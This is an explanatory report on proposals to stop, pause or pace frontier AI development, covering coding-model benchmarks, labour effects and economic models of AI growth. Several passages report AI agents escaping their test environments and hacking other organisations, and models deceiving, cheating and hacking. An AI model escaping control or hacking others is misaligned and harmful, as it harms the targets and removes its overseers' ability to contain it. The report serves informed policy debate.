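# Stopping Frontier AI at a Capability Level, and Who Pays When Coding Is Automated

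## What would it mean to stop frontier AI development at a capability level?

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and a new model tends to outdo the last within months. Some people now argue that developers should stop at a chosen capability level. Under such a rule, companies would keep selling and using their existing models, but nobody would train a more capable one. Much of the current interest in this argument comes from software development, the first profession to use capable models widely. That makes it the easiest place to ask whether existing models are good enough and what has happened to the workers.

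### Building and using a frontier model

Building a model begins with pretraining. The developer collects an enormous body of text and code and trains a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, to predict each next word or word fragment. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the numbers slightly to make later predictions more accurate. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips, so few companies can afford it. Engineers track progress using the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and some proposals for a stop would use this loss to define the capability ceiling.

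After pretraining, a model can continue a passage in almost any style, but it does not reliably do what a user wants, so developers train it further. For coding, the most important method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the steps that earned high scores more likely. Code is easy to score because a computer can run it and check whether the tests pass. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review that credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics. The method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

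Next, the company usually starts using the new model internally. Staff use it for their own code and experiments, including the research that leads to its successor. When AI systems do that research themselves, people in the field call it recursive self-improvement. The company later releases the model to customers, either as a paid service or, if it is an open-weight model, by publishing its weights (the numbers learned in training) so that anyone with the hardware can run it.

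A limit can apply to training, internal use or release. A limit on training stops the developer from creating a stronger model. A ban on release only keeps the model from customers, and the developer can still use it for research. A ban on internal use prevents that research, but the model still exists, so a thief might copy it or later managers might decide to use it.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took mild steps on training, internal use and release. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported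 that it has paused the general release of new frontier models.

### Stop, pause and pacing

People who want limits on AI often misunderstand one another because they use the same few words for different policies. A *stop* means that developers cease training models above a chosen capability level, with no set end date, while existing models stay in use. No major developer or government has adopted one. The closest thing to a current example is the idea of a ceiling on how intelligent a future system may become. Newton (2026) reported it in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* from The Curve, an annual conference of AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders in Berkeley.

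A *pause* is a stop that ends after a set time or when a stated condition is met. The best-known proposal for one is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called for at least six months without training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model.

*Pacing* slows the growth of capability without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, the company continues training and research but doesn't use its newest model to help make the next one.

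Some proposals fit more than one of these categories. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second statement, which has drawn more than 134,000 signatures, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe, and strong public support. This is a pause by definition because it has a condition for ending, but it becomes a stop if scientists never reach that consensus. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the power to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. He regards this as pacing, but for a company that cannot show the improvement, it would work as a pause at a capability level.

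Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", although he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the difference between slowing and stopping is the whole issue. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compared the industry to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, for whom slowing from 90 km/h to 50 is not enough. After reading about the 14-day rule, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off; at 14 days each, the rule would add twelve weeks in total. Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times, and says that Anthropic may lengthen its own.

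### What coding models can do in late 2026

A proposal to stop because models are good enough needs a measure of how good they are. The most widely cited measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It gives models many tasks that people have also done, and rates each task by how long the people took. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete about half the time, by METR's usual convention. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure on 20 November. The main results, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), are that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, so stopping in late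 2027 rather than late 2026 would leave people with very different tools.

METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the company's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, though it thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR also ran a pilot experiment on people working with models (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times. The pilot was a trial of the method on one task, so this figure should not be applied to programming in general.

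The best model overall is not always the best at programming. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 164 on a software engineering index from the research group Epoch AI, behind Fable 5.1 at 167, even though Astra led on the general index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 206 professional tasks ranging from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly on the software tasks.

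Results are much weaker on code from real businesses. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark of ten tasks from private company codebases, such as correcting billing, calculating taxes or migrating customers. The leading setup, Fable 5.1 running in Anthropic's coding tool, resolved 38.8% of its attempts. Ten tasks is a small sample, and the company that ran the test sells in this market. Still, the test is closer to a programmer's ordinary work than most benchmarks are, because the model has to learn an unfamiliar product and follow company conventions that aren't on the public internet.

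Judgment is another weak point. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

"Good enough for professional work" is best read as a claim about tasks rather than whole jobs. A test task gives the model a problem that is already written down and, usually, a way to check the answer. A programmer also has to find out what a customer needs, decide what to leave alone in an old system, review colleagues' changes, and answer for failures. A model may do most of these tasks without eliminating the job, or do fewer of them and still let a team of ten manage with seven. The outcome depends on how the remaining work divides up and how much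 more software people buy when it gets cheaper, and no benchmark measures either.

### Calls to slow down, 2023 to 2026

The proposal to halt at a capability level first reached a wide audience through an open letter in March 2023. The letter called for a six-month pause on developing systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but did not specify how to measure power. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the key developers, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not act quickly. They were not calling for a pause on AI development in general. During the six months, laboratories were to write shared safety rules, audited by outside experts, and improve their existing systems.

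More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no pause followed. Six months later its organiser, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from pausing, and that he had not expected the letter to stop them.

The Future of Life Institute followed in September 2025 with its call to prohibit superintelligence. Employees of frontier AI developers issued their own statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, in late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had broken out of their test environment and hacked another company. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the early count of signatories, which soon passed 1,200. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. By one tally of the first evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's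 staff had signed, as had 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of the staff at Google's AI laboratory.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of large AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and oversight needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, name a capability level or propose an end to training. Some news coverage missed this. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), for example, carried a CNN report that the staff had urged the government to slow development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi supported the statement and stressed that its aim was to prepare the means to coordinate later. He also quoted a harsher response from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought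 the statement played down a danger that many experts consider existential.

The request became more direct in September, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, chiefly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among developers in democratic countries, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He dismissed the 2023 proposal as premature because, he argued, the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

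*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised similar access for evaluators. Musk, who runs a rival developer, wrote, "Dario is right". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read the essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic, and he and Musk could both be right. Executives who publicly favour slowing down have committed to little that would require much sacrifice.

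In early October, discussion of a ceiling on capability returned after three and a half years, this time among people who build the models. Newton heard several speakers at The Curve say that society may want to limit how intelligent a future system becomes, which could amount to a ban on superhuman AI. The speakers gave few details, and the conference rules kept him from naming them. He suggested some forms a cap might take: restrictions on using frontier models for AI research, limits on the computing power or number of copies a system may run, or a ban on deploying models past a certain capability. He noted that all of them would need enforcement powers that do not exist, and the US government opposed such restrictions.

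### Two questions in one

The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked whether developers should risk losing control of civilisation and, in the same paragraph, "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" People often raise these two worries together, but they call for different kinds of answer.

One question is whether society as a whole gains from a stop. Answering it requires weighing the harm that more capable models might do against the medicines, cheaper services and other benefits they might bring. The other question is incidence, meaning who ultimately bears the losses and receives the gains, regardless of who is affected first. Continuing could make the world richer overall while a fairly small group of programmers loses wages and careers. That would be a reason to compensate them, but perhaps not a reason to stop. It is equally possible that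 catastrophic risk justifies a stop that does little for those programmers, since the models that already do part of their work would remain on sale and more employers would adopt them.

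## What is the case for stopping once models are good enough for much professional work?

People who would stop near today's capability level give four reasons. Some think existing models can already do a great deal of good, while more powerful ones would mostly add danger. Others want time for safety research, fear that coding models will soon build their own successors, or object to replacing human workers at all. These reasons lead to different policies, and most of them support a pause or pacing better than a stop with no end date.

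### Spreading existing models first

In *Stop!*, Geoff Ralston (2026), a startup investor and former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, asks frontier AI developers to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and general superintelligence. He argues that companies have only begun to deploy today's models, and that society can gain a lot from using them more widely. Models that improve themselves, however, could become too powerful for anyone to understand, test or control, and people might never regain control once they lost it. He concludes that developers should not take this step until they have clear evidence that it is safe, and he thinks they are nowhere near having it.

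Ralston accepts that stopping may cause some short-term economic pain and that advanced AI could save lives. But he thinks specialised models can deliver much of the benefit. His examples are self-driving cars and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

Ralston needs to show that the next model would add more danger than benefit while firms are still absorbing the current one. Pointing to the unused value in existing models isn't enough, because a firm that has barely touched this year's model might still gain more from next year's. Slow adoption does support his case, since a delay at the frontier sacrifices little benefit while most firms are far behind it. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises the work of the economist Charles Jones, who expects even very fast gains in capability to add only modestly to economic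 growth in the medium term.

*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites simple economic models in which AI that can substitute for human labour raises growth rates tenfold or more. AI would then account for nearly all growth, so stopping it would amount to halting technology in general. The post compares a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880. That comparison is a weak argument against a two-year delay but a strong one against an open-ended stop.

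Someone can also think models are good enough without thinking they are dangerous. In *When will language models be good enough?* (2026), AI researcher Colin Raffel compares them to the Boeing 747. In the 1960s many people expected airliners to keep getting faster, but supersonic flight proved too expensive, and airliners today largely resemble the 747. Raffel writes that training costs have been rising about fivefold a year, and he doubts that most users need what the extra money buys. In a story he retells, a programmer asked Anthropic's Fable model to fix a small interface bug. The model built its own framework for running the app and taking screenshots, then fixed the bug by changing two lines. Raffel would rather see researchers shrink good-enough models than build bigger ones. If he is right about costs, though, the industry will slow down by itself, and nobody needs to impose a limit.

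Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, also points out that people have been calling models "good enough" since GPT-4 and have been wrong. If development had stopped with GPT-4 in 2023, we would not have the coding agents that now finish a week's work. People are bad at judging the value of an ability they have never had, so Raffel's difficulty imagining groundbreaking benefits from better models is only weak evidence that there won't be any.

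Ball's reply works against Raffel but only partly against Ralston, who could agree that the next model will be much more useful and still think the danger outweighs the benefit. Ralston also draws his line at self-improvement and general superintelligence, not at professional usefulness. Despite his title, he wants a pause in the most dangerous work while people find out whether, and under what conditions, they can safely go further.

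Existing models already carry some of the danger, which qualifies Ralston's claim that it lies mostly ahead. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, recounts how OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had escaped control and hacked other organisations. A stop would leave existing models in use. But the incidents also support Ralston, since more capable agents with the same faults could do more harm.

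Specialised models are a weaker substitute for general ones in office work than in science. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, considers a similar proposal to avoid systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. He thinks there may be many useful systems that lack this combination, but he expects the trade-offs to hurt more than advocates hope. Predicting a protein's shape is one well-defined problem, so a narrow system can solve it. A coding agent, by contrast, is useful because it can interpret a vague request, learn an unfamiliar codebase and work for hours unsupervised. If developers removed its generality and autonomy, programmers' employers would lose most of what they are paying for.

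### Time to study the models

Amodei has a different reason for acting now, which follows from his dismissal of the 2023 proposal. The models of that year could not act as coherent agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so extra time would not have helped researchers study such behaviour. Current models do behave in these ways, so researchers can now study how the behaviour arises and test remedies. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if the time were spent on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend).

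He worries about the speed-up from AI helping to build its successors, which he dates to about the summer of 2026. He also worries that within six to twelve months, agents that are more capable than those in the recent incidents, but just as misaligned, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

On this view, slowing down became worthwhile around when models became useful at work. A model that can carry out a long task can earn money for its owner and can also cheat or break into things in ways researchers can study.

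None of this supports a permanent stop. The extra time is valuable mainly because researchers can use it to make later models safe, and a permanent stop would mean no later models. Amodei's reasoning could also be used to argue against slowing down. If researchers learn more from stronger models, a developer can always claim that they need the next generation to learn what matters. His case for slowing down works only if researchers have not yet had time to learn all they can from today's models. That seems plausible, but his company would keep selling models during the slowdown, and he says developers would not lose their commercial advantage if it were coordinated.

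### How long a delay is worth

Carlsmith examines when what he calls capability restraint does good. He starts with an idealised world in which everyone can slow down together and start again when it makes sense. Even there, people would die during the wait from causes that a safe superintelligence might prevent, and civilisation would still face other risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends mostly on how quickly the danger from AI falls in the meantime.

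In symbols, let *r*(*t*) be the chance of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives in year *t*, and let *b* be the background risk that a year of waiting adds. One more year is worth it, roughly, when

*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* + 1) > *b*

Carlsmith suggests two values for *b*. The first is 0.75%, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. The second, for civilisation as a whole, is 0.1%, because he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 10% per century. He assumes that safe superintelligence would remove these risks completely, which favours going faster. Even so, a further year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than a threshold of between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks research could easily achieve that each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

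To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose the risk starts at 20% and each year of research removes a fifth of what remains. The first year cuts the risk by 4 points, the second by 3.2, and later years by less. Waiting is worthwhile for eight years if *b* is 0.75%, and for seventeen if *b* is 0.1%. If research did not reduce the risk, waiting would not be worthwhile even with a risk of 20%. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would demand something like a formal proof of safety before lifting a pause, because they ignore what is lost with each further year of waiting.

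The calculation assumes that people will eventually want superintelligence, and someone who rejects that assumption has no reason to accept the result. It also treats the background risk as fixed, but during a pause weaker AI tools might lower that risk, or might raise it by making biological weapons easier to build.

### When restraint backfires

Outside the idealised world, Carlsmith's main doubt is about algorithms. A coalition of governments can monitor chip factories and data centres, but it can't easily monitor people devising better training methods. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth would need about four and a half. A pause might slow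 this progress by reducing the number of experiments, or automated research might speed it up. He guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of enforcing the limit for at least a few years. He doubts it could do so for decades, but he thinks the first few years would be the most valuable for research.

Carlsmith is less pessimistic than many people about whether rivals would cooperate. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your competitor does, and 10% if you both go slowly. If you expect the competitor to rush, you have a reason to rush too. But if you expect it to wait, rushing adds 40 points of risk, so you would probably prefer to wait. Because each side's best choice depends on what it expects from the other, expecting a race can help cause one. Carlsmith admits that this reasoning fails when a leader doesn't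 believe in the danger and may rush whatever anyone else does.

Restraint can also do harm, and Carlsmith worries most that it will concentrate power. Within one country, a regulator can approve or reject products without making them, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. The United States and China have no neutral regulator between them. An international body that judged whether the next model was safe would have to see the developer's secret methods, and each government would expect those secrets to reach its rival. Two ways around this are to pool everything in a single international project or to have one dominant power impose the rules on everyone else. Carlsmith finds both alarming. He also worries that democracies might give up their lead to authoritarian states, that a badly run attempt might cause a political backlash, and that progress might build up during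 a pause and then reach society all at once.

For these reasons he favours a system that sets conditions at each new level of capability and lets developers proceed once they meet them. He thinks never developing superintelligence would be "a serious mistake". More importantly, he thinks nobody could enforce that decision for ever, so the time gained by restraint has to be used to make the technology safe.

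Others doubt that development would restart at all. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that AI progress depends on investors' momentum in the short run and on Moore's law, the long-term improvement in computer chips. On this view, a pause that broke the momentum would lead to an "AI winter", and the world might never get superintelligence. wolajacy considers that worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The argument leaves out better algorithms, which have been reducing the need for computing power very quickly, according to the estimate Carlsmith uses. Still, investors do lose confidence, and a pause meant to last two years could last much longer. Pacing avoids most of this problem because the companies would keep releasing better products.

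### When coding models do AI research

Automating software work could also speed up AI research. Much of that research consists of writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks, so a model that can do much of a programmer's job can also do much of an AI researcher's. If better models speed up the research that produces their successors, capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to control them. Models may therefore become dangerous at close to the level where they become good enough for professional programming. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to stop at or before that level, even if the coding itself is harmless.

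The first part of the argument is well supported. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could hardly produce a sensible line of code four years earlier and now does most of the programming at the leading AI companies. He now believes that developers should pursue self-improvement very carefully, "if at all". Ralston wants researchers to abandon it.

But faster coding speeds up only part of a research project. If coding takes 60% of the time, making it ten times faster would cut the total to 46% of the original, so the project would run about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 2.5 times as fast. The rest of the time goes on deciding what to try, waiting for experiments and working out what the results mean. METR's findings on evaluation design and on Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest that models are still weak at some of this. So there seems to be a gap between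 professional coding ability and runaway self-improvement, but nobody knows how wide it is, and it is probably shrinking.

In September, the economics blogger Noah Smith published a guest post by the writer Ramez Naam, who argued that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly makes itself far more capable, is not imminent. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) complains that almost every conversation about AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about this possibility, and he increasingly doubts that it is the right subject. If Naam is right, the case for stopping at professional-level coding is much less urgent. Amodei's case for more safety research would still hold, because agents don't need to improve themselves to carry out a damaging cyberattack.

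Another problem with stopping training is that researchers would still have existing coding models and could use them to find better algorithms. If the danger comes from AI doing AI research, limiting that use directly makes more sense. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a very mild example of such a limit. This approach would let ordinary programmers have better tools, although outsiders would find it harder to check than a limit on large training runs.

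### Objecting to the replacement of workers

All of these safety arguments fail if advanced AI is not especially dangerous, and anyone who believes that will need a different reason to stop. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry. The industry may well benefit from the story, but that doesn't make it false, and the incidents of 2026 still happened.

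The journalist Garrison Lovely makes a case for stopping in his book *Obsolete*, published in September 2026. He calls the industry's work the "Obsoleting Project" and describes it as an attempt to build a machine that produces labour itself, in a prologue extract included in his announcement *“Sam Altman Would Hate It”* (2026). His evidence for this aim comes from the companies. OpenAI, for instance, defines artificial general intelligence as a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

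Lovely's argument is mainly about power. Earlier machines, such as the loom and the tractor, replaced some labour, but owners still needed people. A machine that could do any job would remove that need. The gains would go to those who owned the machines, and everyone else would lose both their income and their ability to bargain for a share. This would happen even if the machines worked exactly as intended, so Lovely thinks solving the technical problem of alignment would not be enough and concludes that it is wrong to aim for such machines at all.

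*We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* (Lovely, 2026), a response to the AI employees' statement of July 2026, calls a pause button welcome but "wholly inadequate". For most of the time he was writing his book, Lovely's main recommendation was to "build a pause button", but he came to think that people liked the idea chiefly because it was so hard to object to. A pause makes sense for someone who wants the technology later, in a safer form, and Lovely doesn't want universal replacement of labour at any date. He does value deep learning, the technique behind current AI, and wants to point it at different goals. He also thinks a stop is politically possible. He credits the Nuclear Freeze movement of the 1980s with getting President Reagan to reverse himself on arms control, and thinks a public campaign could do something similar with AI.

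A longer extract, Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026), traces the wish to replace workers through automation to Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of early computing machines. Babbage wanted to divide work into small, measurable tasks and saw automation as a check on workers' idleness and dishonesty. Lovely connects this to Amazon, where workers have alleged that the company used algorithms to monitor them and stifle union organising. The history makes a good case that employers value automation for the control it gives them as well as the savings.

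His figures are less convincing. He cites a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which more than 40% of over a thousand large employers planned to cut staff because of automation by 2030, but the forum's announcement of that report highlighted 78 million new job opportunities over the same period. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are each worth between $140 million and $167 million per employee, against $30 million at most for the top companies of recent decades. Those valuations reflect what investors expect the companies to earn, not how many people elsewhere have lost their jobs or who will end up with the money.

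Some of the harm Lovely has in mind wouldn't show up in employment figures. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of the book, begins with a software engineer whose company has adopted AI. When his team gets stuck on a hard problem, colleagues now ask why he doesn't just give it to Claude, and Claude usually solves it within minutes. He still has his job, but his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority, and he feels replaceable.

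Of the four arguments, only Lovely's calls for a stop with no end date, but it doesn't fit well with stopping at "good enough". The engineer's trouble comes from a model that already exists. If replacing workers is the objection, it applies to spreading today's coding agents as well as to training better ones. Ralston wants companies to adopt existing models more widely, and Lovely's reasoning gives workers grounds to resist that, so the two men could campaign together for a stop and then disagree about what employers should do next.

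One possible answer to Lovely is to let automation continue and share the proceeds through taxes or public ownership. That would address lost income but would do less about lost bargaining power, because people would have to win and keep those payments from owners who no longer needed their work. This part of Lovely's case is the hardest to answer. But his own remedy could also concentrate power. Carlsmith warns that an authority able to hold back AI development worldwide would itself have extraordinary power, so people who worry about concentrated power shouldn't assume restraint helps. An open-ended stop would need such an authority for longer than any pause would.

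## What would be given up by stopping?

After a stop, today's models would stay on sale and firms would keep finding uses for them. Society would give up the difference between what those models eventually deliver and what better ones would have delivered. Nobody has measured that difference directly. Surveys show how much firms use current models, and economists have simulated how much far more capable systems could add to growth, but the simulated effects vary widely. In three scenarios that Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) modelled for the Anthropic Institute, the effect by 2030 ranges from less than half a percentage point of extra growth to an economy growing 15% a year.

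### What firms have yet to use

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large panel of businesses whether they use AI. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's summary of the results, reports that the share of all businesses saying yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the October data and found a rate of 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees, against 23.8% among those with 20 to 49. The higher rate among big firms matters because they employ so many people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees.

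Other sources give higher numbers, largely because they cover different groups. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms with a survey of individuals, about 41% of whom used generative AI for work in November 2025. Many people evidently use a chatbot at work before their employer would call itself an adopter. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but that figure comes from the payments company Ramp, whose data are not a sample of all firms.

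Many firms use AI without yet getting much out of it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. AI was in use at 69% of their firms, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by only 1.4% over the next three years, even though it can finish a week's programming unsupervised.

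In a talk at the San Francisco Fed, the Stanford economist Charles Jones explained that electricity and computers took decades to raise output because firms had to redesign factories and reorganise work before the new machines were much use (*AI and Economic Growth*, Jones, 2025). If AI follows the same course, much of the gain from today's models is still to come, and a stop would not prevent it. This is Ralston's argument for spreading existing models first, and the surveys broadly support him.

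Adoption rates alone don't settle the matter, because a firm may hold back either because it hasn't yet reorganised, in which case time will help, or because it tried the current model and found that it didn't work well enough. On the private business code in Specific Labs' benchmark, the best setup failed on more than 60% of its attempts. A company whose billing system is too hard for today's model gains little from another five years with the same model.

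Existing abilities could also keep getting cheaper after a stop. *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online* (Taylor, 2026) lists a study in which Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and Nadav Tadelis found that the price of what they call intelligence, bought from commercial models, has fallen roughly a thousandfold. Open-source models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. A rule against training models above a chosen level would still let developers build smaller and cheaper ones below it. But some of the price fall probably came from the race to build the next frontier model, and that part would slow.

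### RAND's comparison of tools and agents

The most detailed attempt to estimate the economic value of the more capable systems comes from RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work. In "Agent World", AI systems can replace workers and researchers entirely, and firms can make as many copies as their computers can run.

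Both start from a standard equation for output. In Tool World it is

*Y* = *K*ᵅ(*AL*)¹⁻ᵅ

where *K* is the stock of machines and buildings, *L* is the number of human workers, *A* is the level of technology and α is 0.35. In Agent World the workforce includes *N* AI agents, each doing the work of ω people:

*Y* = *K*ᵅ[*A*(*L* + ω*N*)]¹⁻ᵅ

Sytsma lets ω vary from 1 to 10. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy has bought, and hardware gets 15% cheaper each year until it reaches a floor. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, agents can help increase their own number, so it grows faster than the hardware does. They also do research, which raises *A*. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive, but the number of people still limits everything.

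He ran the model 1,000 times with different values drawn from these ranges. The economy grows by 1.8% a year without AI, 2.0% in Tool World, and an average of 5.8% in Agent World. Agent World's median is lower, at 4.6%, because a few runs with explosive growth pull up the average. By 2045, Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's. Tool World does slightly better in about 2% of runs, usually because Agent World has too little computing power and its agents are inefficient.

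The result depends heavily on a few guesses. The most influential is how many agents a given amount of computing power can support. Sytsma allows this number to vary a thousandfold and classes it as highly speculative, with no direct evidence. He also assumes that agents are safe, that they substitute perfectly for people, and that displaced workers move smoothly into other work. He offers the growth figures as an upper bound on the gains, so they are not a forecast.

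Today's coding agents already do more on their own than Tool World permits, so an economy that stopped at the level of late 2026 would keep some of Agent World's gains, but perhaps not many. In the simulations, economies where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers grow only slightly faster than Tool World, and the enormous gains appear where agents make up more than 90%. METR doubts that even Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, let alone research in general. If Sytsma's model is even roughly right, most of the value lies in systems that developers have not yet built.

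He also estimates that Tool World would need to offer benefits, in safety or anything else, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's GDP to make up for the lost output, depending on how much society dislikes risk. This is less than a 3.6-fold difference in the size of the economy might suggest, because the gap opens late and he discounts future output by 8% a year. If the growth advantage continued after 2045, the estimate would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP. Getting agents that can multiply themselves one year sooner is worth about 60% of a year's GDP in the median run, with a plausible range of 20% to 380%. On these figures, a short delay is expensive, provided that such agents are coming at all.

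### Weak links

Jones gives the main reason to expect AI to have only modest effects on growth for a decade or two. He accepts that AI may well speed up growth, but argues that the large gains will be delayed by "weak links", which are tasks that production requires but machines can't yet do well (Jones, 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, *Journal of Economic Perspectives*). Computers now have about 100 million times as many transistors as in the early 1970s, but productivity has grown far less because people still have to decide what to compute.

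Suppose a drug company spends half its budget on laboratory work and half on clinical trials. AI makes the laboratory work ten times as productive and does nothing for the trials. The resulting increase in drug output depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by about 82%. Even if the laboratory work became infinitely productive, output would only double unless the trials also became faster.

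Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. Let *s* be the share of GDP that now goes to some group of tasks, and σ the elasticity of substitution. If AI becomes infinitely productive at those tasks and nothing else changes, GDP is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))ᵏ, where *k* = σ/(1 − σ)

They prefer a σ of 0.3. The table shows the rise in GDP for software alone, and for cognitive work, assuming it accounts for half of all pay.

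| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Infinite software (2% of GDP) | Infinite cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% |

Unlimited free software would make the United States about 2% richer at most, unless tasks substitute for one another much more easily than Jones and Tonetti believe. This estimate is a useful check on large claims about coding models. But it covers only the work that software does today, and people might use free software to automate other work.

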